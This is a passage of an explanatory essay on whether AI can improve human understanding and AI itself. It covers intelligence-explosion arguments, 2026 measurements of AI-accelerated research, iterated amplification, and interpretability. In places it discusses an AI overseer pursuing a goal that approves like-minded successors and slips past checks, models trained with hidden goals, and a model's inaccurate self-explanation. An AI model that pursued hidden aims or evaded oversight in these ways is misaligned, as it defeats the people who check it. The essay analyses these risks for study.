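Suppose a supplier raises a price by 25 per cent and then offers a 20 per cent discount, and a shop manager asks an AI system whether the shop is paying more than before.

With the bypassing tool, the manager gets the correct answer in about 30 seconds. The price is the same as before, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

The building tool first asks for a guess. The manager says the shop is paying 5 per cent more. The tool suggests trying it with an item that used to cost £100. The manager works out that the price rose to £125 and that 20 per cent of £125 is £25, so the discount brings it back to £100. The tool asks why a smaller percentage was enough to cancel a larger one, and the manager sees that the discount applies to a bigger number. The tool then asks what discount would cancel a rise of 50 per cent. The manager tries £150 and finds that the discount would have to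 be a third. The exchange takes about four minutes.

A month later, in a meeting, another supplier proposes a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent discount. A manager who remembers only that the last rise and discount cancelled out may assume that these do too, but one who worked through the earlier calculation can see that £100 becomes £110 and then £99, so the shop would pay slightly less.

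If the second manager can now answer such questions in ten seconds, each answer takes 20 seconds less than asking the bypassing tool. The lesson took an extra three and a half minutes, so the manager recovers that time after 11 more questions. Someone who negotiates prices every week will recover it soon. Someone who meets the problem once a year never will, so the lesson is worthwhile for them only if a mistake in a meeting would be expensive.

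### When bypassing is the better choice

Most questions are more like the once-a-year question. Nobody can learn to do everything they need done, and Maier and colleagues point out that handing work to a tool can free attention for something more important. Whether this does harm depends on whether the person wanted the skill they handed over. Licklider spent hours plotting graphs and then saw the answer in seconds. If a program had plotted them for him, he would still have done the thinking himself.

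Bypassing understanding can also let people do work they otherwise couldn't. Shen and Tamkin mention an earlier study in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science. Its researchers called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants lost their new abilities when they no longer had it. That would be a poor result for a data science course, but it may be a very good one for a consultant with a single dataset to analyse.

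In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026), 331 Microsoft developers described what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 45 per cent of the answers concerned familiar work done faster, but 37 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach or not worth attempting. These are self-reports from the 9 per cent who replied, and they probably overrepresent enthusiasts. Even so, a test of unaided skill would not measure any of this new work.

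Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. Bypassing understanding is risky here because the person who approves the work is often the only check on it. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial lost most on debugging, the skill they would need to find an AI system's mistakes. Established skills may fade too. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after months of using AI to find growths in the bowel, found fewer of them when they worked without it. Regular sessions without AI might be enough to preserve the doctors' skill, since they had it before they used AI, but a developer who has only ever delegated Trio would still have to learn it.

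## Is Engelbart's loop a precedent for AI that improves or aligns AI?

Engelbart's loop depended on people, who had to learn each new tool and then think of the next one. His staff could improve tools such as their text editor, but not their own brains. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a loop in which the thinker also improves.

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

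### What changes when the thinker improves

I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't address how large each gain would be. If each gain is only half the one before, improvement soon levels off. The philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: when a system becomes more intelligent by some amount, the systems it can design become more intelligent by the same amount.

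Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about the feedback multiplier, k, and described three possibilities:

| Value of k | Yudkowsky's name | Argument for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each further gain needs exponentially more computing | Life goes on much as before |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries | Growth speeds up gradually |
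| Far above 1 | Intelligence explosion | AI can improve its own hardware and algorithms | One system may pull far ahead very quickly |

In the first case, an AI system's returns grow only as the logarithm of the work it invests. With logarithms in base 10, a million units of work might produce a gain of 6 units. If the system invests those 6 units as well, the gain rises to 6.0000026, so reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing.

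Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion by pointing to a limit on every earlier human advance. Farming, science and computers all helped people discover more, but nobody could use those discoveries to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent. He also argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each improvement in our ancestors' intelligence, though he called his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". The first argument is stronger, and it gives a good reason to expect a higher k than Engelbart's laboratory had, but it doesn't show that k would exceed 1.

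The speed of each round matters too, as Yudkowsky showed with Fermi's reactor. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from a splitting uranium atom arrive late. Without them, the reactor's multiplication factor, k, would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, and it took two minutes to double. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the late neutrons correspond to improvements that need a new chip factory, and the rest correspond to software improvements, which a system could use almost at once.

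Improving the thinker also moves the bottleneck. In the aircraft manufacturer's ten-month projects, instant programming still left six months of other work. Suppose an AI research project also takes ten months, with four spent programming, three deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and three waiting for experiments to run. A system that did the first two parts instantly would leave three months, a speed-up of about 3.3. By Amdahl's law, any further speed-up would have to come from shortening the wait for experiments. More computers would help, and so would better judgement, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

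### A model with computing power and experiments

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes these limits in a simple model. Cotra works at METR, which ran the trials in which programmers misjudged their own speed. Her model treats an AI system's capability as the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Anthropic sometimes calls software improvements "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as extra computers.

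She asks how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled while computing power has grown at its old rate:

1. Software has to improve by more than twice as fast, because it is only one of the two sources of progress. If it used to supply half of the progress, it has to go three times as fast. If it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for other uncertainties and uses a range of 2 to 3.
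2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so labour is only one ingredient of better software. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the speed of discovery proportional to √(L × C), where L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. With C unchanged, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra's guess for the required speed-up in labour is about 10.

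The third step is important for Engelbart's thesis. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory that doubles its pace and then holds it steady needs more and more help from AI, even though its gain looks like a constant factor. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The square root in the second step is more optimistic than it looks, because it puts no ceiling on progress. With the same computers, 100 times the labour gives 10 times the progress, and 10,000 times the labour gives 100 times. In the ten-month project, no amount of labour could give more than 3.3 times. The two assumptions give very different answers only when AI helps a lot, so today's figures are a poor guide to which is right.

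### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Google DeepMind's evidence from October was mostly against a strong loop. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, and found that AI is automating some components but humans remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the report. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes in which AI did nearly three-quarters or more of the work rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. But about 88 per cent of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

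In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Kavukcuoglu was using the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. Such help can be valuable without making the whole process much faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn. But its parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so we can't tell from the busier release schedule how much of the progress came from AI.

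Anthropic has published more measurements, which suggest the opposite. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In one recurring test, a model tries to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

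Such results are much larger than the effect on the company's overall progress:

| What was compared at Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 |
| Staff estimates of their output with AI against without, March 2026 (median of 130 people) | 4 |
| Rate of progress on a capability index, since October 2025 against the previous year and a half | 1.9 |

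The periods differ, but the pattern fits Amdahl's law. Anthropic says lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and expects the real figure in March was somewhat below its staff's estimate. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who saw in Anthropic's account "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

The last figure in the table is more credible because outsiders calculated it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, without payment, interviewing about 15 people and examining data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled.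 When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. The public can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

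Whether the acceleration is slightly under or slightly over a factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a company report from August. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

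A real acceleration at Anthropic now seems likely, and it is better evidence for a working loop than anything from Engelbart's laboratory. But one faster year doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, so we don't yet know whether the acceleration compounds. Anthropic argues that even if its models never acquire good research judgement, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because people would spend their time on the small part of the work that sets its direction. That doesn't follow, because even an enormous gain can have a limit. If setting the direction takes 5 per cent of the work and never gets faster, automating everything else makes the whole at most 20 times as fast.

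The ceiling would disappear if the models also learned to set the direction, and there is some evidence that they are improving at it. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another model, which could see how things turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 per cent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent when it came from the best model of April 2026. Because the researchers had made a mistake in every case, these results don't show that the models have better judgement overall. Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse and the text editor, could not improve in this way because they did not suggest what to investigate next.

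Human checking may become the next limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic, however, warns that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will hold up development. A company could avoid this delay by having AI review the code, but it would then have to know that the AI reviewer is reliable.

### Splitting a question among assistants

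Good's condition that the machine be docile is now the subject of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers. This stops working when the answers are too difficult for people to judge. Paul Christiano, an American researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way round the problem called iterated amplification, which he set out with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018. It works in rounds:

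1. Start with an assistant that is weaker than a person but reliable at easy questions.
2. Amplify it. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the assistant, and combines the answers. The group can answer questions that neither the person nor the assistant could manage alone.
3. Distil the result. Train a new assistant to give, in one step, the answer that the whole group would have given.
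4. Repeat with copies of the new assistant, which can take on harder parts.

Suppose a town official wants to know whether an electric bus would be better than a diesel one. The official asks one copy of an AI assistant to calculate the cost of a diesel bus over 12 years. It adds £200,000 for the bus to £25,000 a year for fuel and gets £500,000. A second copy does the same for an electric bus, with £350,000 for the bus and £9,000 a year for electricity, and gets £458,000. A third reports that the longest daily route is 180 kilometres and the electric bus can travel 200 kilometres on a charge. The official concludes that the electric bus would do the job and save £42,000.

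After training on many examples like this, the new assistant can answer the whole question about buses by itself. In the next round, the official can ask how the town should cut its transport emissions, and assign the buses to one copy of the assistant, the refuse lorries to another and the council's cars to a third. At every stage, the official can judge answers with help from assistants trained in earlier rounds.

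This is Engelbart's strategy with a different product. Each round uses the last round's assistant to build the next one, and the official resembles the person at the top of his chain of contractors. Christiano and his colleagues tested the idea on five simple algorithmic problems, and systems trained this way did about as well as systems trained on the correct answers. But a program split up the problems, and the researchers knew the answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split up a question whose answer nobody knows.

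### Automated alignment researchers

OpenAI adopted a related plan in July 2023. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" within four years and run many copies of it to align more capable systems. They planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, to search models for hidden problems, and to test their methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

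In its first major paper, in December 2023, the team asked whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability.

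In April 2026 Anthropic gave the same kind of problem to a team of agents running on Claude. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's score and the score of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. If the two scores were 60 and 80 per cent, for example, the researchers would have reached about 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4.

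The agents designed every experiment themselves, which makes this an impressive piece of automated research. But they worked about ten times as many hours as the two people they were compared with, who would have worked about 80 hours between them in a normal week. A more serious limitation is that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents could try an idea, look at the score and try another, but researchers aligning a system more capable than themselves would have no correct answers to score against. Anthropic also found that the result didn't transfer cleanly to its full-sized models.

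### When the overseer is flawed

People usually notice when a tool is faulty. Anyone who writes with a pencil tied to a brick notices the problem within a sentence, and Engelbart's staff complained loudly about makeshift software. But people use an AI overseer for questions they can't judge themselves, so its mistakes may look like good answers.

Suppose the assistant in the bus example took the range of 200 kilometres from a summer test, and the bus manages only 150 in January. The official sees a sensible number and approves the purchase. The next assistant learns from this answer, and later assistants learn from that assistant. In Engelbart's laboratory, a stranded bus would have exposed the mistake, but a chain of assistants may go through several rounds of training before anybody drives the route.

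The arithmetic of k also applies to faults, except that a low k is now better. Anthropic estimated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. If each stage catches a third of the faults it inherits, passes on the rest and adds one of its own, the number of faults levels off at three. But one blind spot can make an overseer approve several kinds of bad answer. If each missed fault produces 1.5 faults in the next assistant, the multiplier is 2/3 × 1.5, or 1, and the number of faults grows by one at every stage without limit.

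This assumes that faults are accidents. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI system pursuing a goal may work around obstacles, unlike the uranium bricks in a reactor, which don't push the control rod back out. An overseer with such a goal might approve successors that shared it, and checks designed to find random mistakes could miss the pattern.

A chain of overseers therefore stays sound only if several things are true:

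- the first assistant is reliable on the questions people give it;
- people can split hard questions into parts without losing what matters;
- training copies the group's answers without adding faults or aims of its own;
- checks find and remove faults faster than the chain multiplies them, using some evidence that doesn't come from the chain itself.

Yudkowsky doubted the second and third conditions in a 2018 response to Christiano. He didn't expect a large number of limited assistants, each seeing one small part, to add up to a first-rate thinker, and he thought that training a system to copy exactly the desired behaviour and nothing else was an unsolved problem. The bus example somewhat supports the first doubt, because every assistant could answer its question perfectly without any of them noticing that the town might do better with a tram.

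Leike has defended the last condition by arguing that evaluating research is easier than doing it, as in much of science. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that this may not hold for alignment research, because AI could produce work that looks convincing but is wrong, and the people in charge might not be able to tell. Leike's claim is strongest where a result can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion, such as a proof that a computer can check or a program that either runs or crashes. Much alignment research has no such test, because a harmless system and one that is hiding a harmful aim can give the same answers.

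Researchers can measure the checking by planting a flaw and seeing whether the checkers find it. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on agents that searched for a hidden goal its researchers had trained into a model. A single agent identified the goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

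## Can better tools keep human understanding level with advanced AI?

Understanding the results an advanced AI system produces is different from understanding how it works inside. A mathematician can master a proof without knowing how the AI system found it, and an engineer can trace how a system recognises cats without learning anything new about cats.

In 1962 Engelbart imagined a computer that would store structures too intricate for people to read and would display images they could understand. He thought nobody needed to care about the stored form as long as the display matched the user's idea of how the information fitted together. This was reasonable for an architect's drawings, because programmers had designed the stored form and could check the display against it. But the billions of numbers inside a modern AI model come from training, so there is no design to check a picture of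 them against, and a picture that is easy to understand can still be wrong.

### What players learned from Go and chess programs

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Shin and colleagues examined whether professionals played better afterwards in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and compared those moves with the program's choices across 58 billion simulated positions. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo. They also tried previously unseen moves more often, and such moves became more likely to be good.

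An AI program judged the moves, so a player who had memorised the moves it rated highly would score well without knowing why they worked. In a separate study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that players improved most early in the game, when memorising helps most. The new moves suggest that players did more than copy, but neither study's researchers asked them to explain their choices.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people directly what AlphaZero had learned about chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that went with particular plans, and kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then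 did better on new positions of the same kind.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, grandmasters have already had decades of practice, so the result is good evidence that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge. It doesn't show that people can catch up, because the best programs remain far stronger than any player.

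Falling behind machines also matters less in a game than in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, points out that Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become. Mathematics is cumulative, so anyone who wants to extend a result needs some grasp of earlier work.

### How fast do mathematicians digest AI's proofs?

By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in six months of 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The count does not measure how many people understand the solutions.

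In one case, people's main contribution was to understand an AI's ideas. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of villages. Their algorithm finds it in time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

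People can have a method without fully understanding it, as had already happened with the same problem. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for it that they could prove was as fast as possible, although nobody knew how fast that was. Their algorithm runs in linear time if any algorithm for the problem can. People had therefore had a linear-time method for over twenty years without knowing it.

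The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows a rough measurement of how quickly people can absorb an important result. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there was some fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm needed at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's algorithm needs about

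2^(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, ignoring constants. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | An internal Claude model finds the core of a refutation |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its own refutation |
| By 28 October | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali post simpler proofs |
| 21 November | A blogger with a physics doctorate outlines the argument |
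| 28 November | An elementary refutation is available |

The first simplifications appear in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a Computational Complexity post in which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone wanting to understand the proof. Siggy's *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) gives an outline, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) is the last entry. A result that complexity theorists had long assumed was impossible thus became accessible to outsiders within about a month.

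This is probably close to the best case. The hypothesis was famous, so many capable people wanted to explain why it had failed, and AI may have helped them too. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers worked with Claude to improve its presentation. Even so, the online archive Hexagon labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

Less famous results receive less attention. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. Five weeks later a group of mathematicians announced a forum for discussing such papers. Their announcement, MathHelm (2026), notes that people had not verified most of the collection. If each manuscript took a specialist a week to understand, the whole set would take one person about 14 years, or 722 specialists a week each. Mathematics has enough people for that, but MathHelm's founders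 explain that each of them can assess only a small part of the collection, and that useful comments are scattered and easy to miss. The forum is meant to solve the same problem of organisation as Engelbart's shared repositories.

Some experts can already use methods they know to start understanding the new proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He recognised the technique but was surprised by where the model had used it. If many AI proofs combine known methods in unexpected ways, people should be able to learn from them much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. People will take longer to understand future proofs if these rest on long chains of unfamiliar concepts.

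Understanding would also make the results more useful. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who grasped the new ideas would do many things with them, some of practical value. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to understand and apply the ideas for them.

### What a checked proof gives someone who can't follow it

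Computer-checked proofs have grown much longer since the four-colour theorem. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and that he posted four pages and a formal proof of 17 million lines. Reading the formal proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

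A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, breaks an argument into steps so basic that a small program can check each one, so nobody needs to read the proof to be assured that it is correct. A mathematician who can't follow the argument can still rely on the theorem and use it in other proofs. But checking the proof this way doesn't show why the theorem is true or whether the same method would solve a similar problem.

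The reader still has to understand the statement, because a checker only confirms that the proof establishes what someone wrote in Lean, which can differ from what they meant. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless statement involving subtraction might be true for a reason unrelated to the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 per cent of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release had complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

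Checking a statement is much easier than following a proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the Lean statement without judging the proof, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that would still be enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

Machines are also becoming quicker at producing certificates. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in the summer to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in some 13 million lines. By November the company could do it in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast. There is no sign that people's understanding of the proof sped up as much.

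However, mathematicians relied on arguments that none of them fully understood long before AI wrote any. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine describes it as a proof that no human had fully understood. The company Axiom Math formalised it in the autumn of 2026 and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The specialists who checked one another's work had missed these errors, but their checking was sound overall.

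### Looking inside the models

Only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers could learn little about how the model found the others. Even a full record of its attempts would not show what happened inside the network.

Go is a good example of this gap. Players had studied the free program KataGo for years when, in early 2023, researchers trained another program to search for its weaknesses. The search revealed that KataGo could rate a ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe when the group was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and beat a program based on KataGo in 14 of 15 games. Professionals had learned a lot from such programs' moves without finding it.

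Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku published in March 2025, Anthropic replaced parts of the network with simpler components, each of which responded to something recognisable, and traced how they affected one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas activated others for Austin. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total and worked out the last digit in parallel, then combined the results to get 95.

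When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. That method works, but the model had used a different one. Someone learning arithmetic could safely use the explanation, because they can test it on other sums, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model works.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried, and tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. That is very slow for a system in constant use, so researchers have also used AI to do the explaining. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 propose a description, such as "references to films", for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. To score a description, OpenAI had GPT-4 predict from the description alone when the neuron would be active, then compared the prediction with the neuron's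 real activity. A little over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

That is a low success rate, and newer explainers should do better. The scoring method matters more, because it tests a description against the network itself instead of asking whether people find it convincing. But a description that helps GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity may not help a person predict what the model will do, so human comprehension needs a separate test.

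Been Kim, who helped teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, proposed with four colleagues in 2025 that models should actively help people understand them. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, the model would talk with the user, work out what the user already knows, and adapt its explanation, much as a good tutor does. This could be much better than giving everyone the same diagram. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach sacrifices completeness and is less suitable where the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. A model can also give a false account of itself without being deceptive, as the error about addition shows.

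### How much time does a better tool buy?

If the amount people need to understand doubles every T years, and a tool makes them G times as good at understanding it, the tool keeps them level for

T × log₂ G

years. With a doubling every year, a one-time tenfold gain buys about 3.3 years, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is roughly 10. The most that clerical help could have given Licklider, a little under seven times, would buy about 2.7 years.

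The table assumes that people are just keeping up at the start, and that the amount to understand doubles every year:

| Improvement in comprehension | Years before people fall behind |
|---|---|
| Tenfold, once | 3.3 |
| A hundredfold, once | 6.6 |
| Tenfold, then 20% a year | 4.5 |
| Tenfold, then 50% a year | 8.0 |
| Tenfold, then 100% a year | Never |

Whether better tools can keep people level with advanced AI depends on Engelbart's distinction between fixed and compounding gains. The amount to be understood eventually outgrows even a fixed hundredfold gain, and a gain that compounds too slowly only delays this. To stay level permanently, people would have to get better at understanding as fast as that amount grows.

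Nobody knows whether a yearly doubling is the right assumption. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, the main archive for new papers in mathematics and physics, doubled in some areas in under 12 months, but adds that the value of these papers is hard to measure. Ten papers may contain one new idea between them. A simpler proof can also reduce how much everyone else has to learn, as the short versions of the 3-SAT argument did. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing responses than for predicting a date.

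### Four responses

The most ambitious response is to build tools for understanding whose benefits compound. AI offers a better chance of this than Engelbart had, because the systems that produce difficult results can also simplify and explain them, and may get better at explaining as they get better at producing results. But people still have to absorb the explanation, which limits the gains, as in Amdahl's law. If deciphering a proof takes half of a mathematician's time, perfectly clear writing would at most double their speed. Further gains would have to come from better teaching, or from new concepts that make several results easier at once. Such concepts can eventually help a great deal. Calculus was once at the limit of what the best mathematicians could do, and students now learn it at school, but that change took centuries.

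People can also limit themselves to understanding what their decisions require. For example, an engineer deciding whether to replace the company's scheduling software needs only one result from Szeider's note on the 3-SAT refutation. Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the number of variables and conditions reaches 2^131071. That number has more than 39,000 digits and is far larger than any input that fits in a computer's memory.

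This kind of selection has the same limit as a better tool. If only a tenth of the results matter for decisions, ignoring the rest gives people another 3.3 years, or longer if the relevant part grows more slowly than the total. Someone also has to decide what is relevant. The engineer needs Szeider's conclusion, but Szeider needed to understand the algorithm's details. A later variant might be fast on ordinary inputs, and if too few people study results in depth, nobody will notice that the answer has changed.

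Relying on checks can scale much further, because machines do most of the checking. Left to Solve, a website that invites AI agents to attack open problems, uses a proof checker to decide what counts as a solution. It lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939, about 3 per cent, already have a statement in Lean. Even in mathematics, people or AI systems must first turn most questions into a form that a checker can use. It is far harder to state exactly what it would mean for a hospital's AI system to treat patients fairly, or for a model to have no harmful aims. In *ProofForum* (2026), the mathematician Marco Trombetti insists that "generation is not verification" and proposes an open space where mathematicians would examine, correct and eventually validate AI results. This would keep people involved in the checking, but their limited time would again restrict how much could be checked.

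The remaining option is to slow AI development. Aaronson wants the mathematics and computer science communities to press AI companies on the pace of progress as well as on alignment. If the amount to be understood doubled every two years instead of every year, a tenfold gain in comprehension would let people keep up for 6.6 years. Slower growth helps even more when people are improving steadily. If comprehension rose tenfold and then grew by 20 per cent a year, people would keep up for about 14 years, compared with 4.5 with yearly doubling.

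Slowing down would also delay useful discoveries, which is a serious drawback. It would be hard to sustain if some companies or countries refused to take part, because their new systems would keep adding to what people need to understand. The extra years would help only if researchers used them to learn more about the models they already had. Otherwise, they would face the same gap when development resumed.
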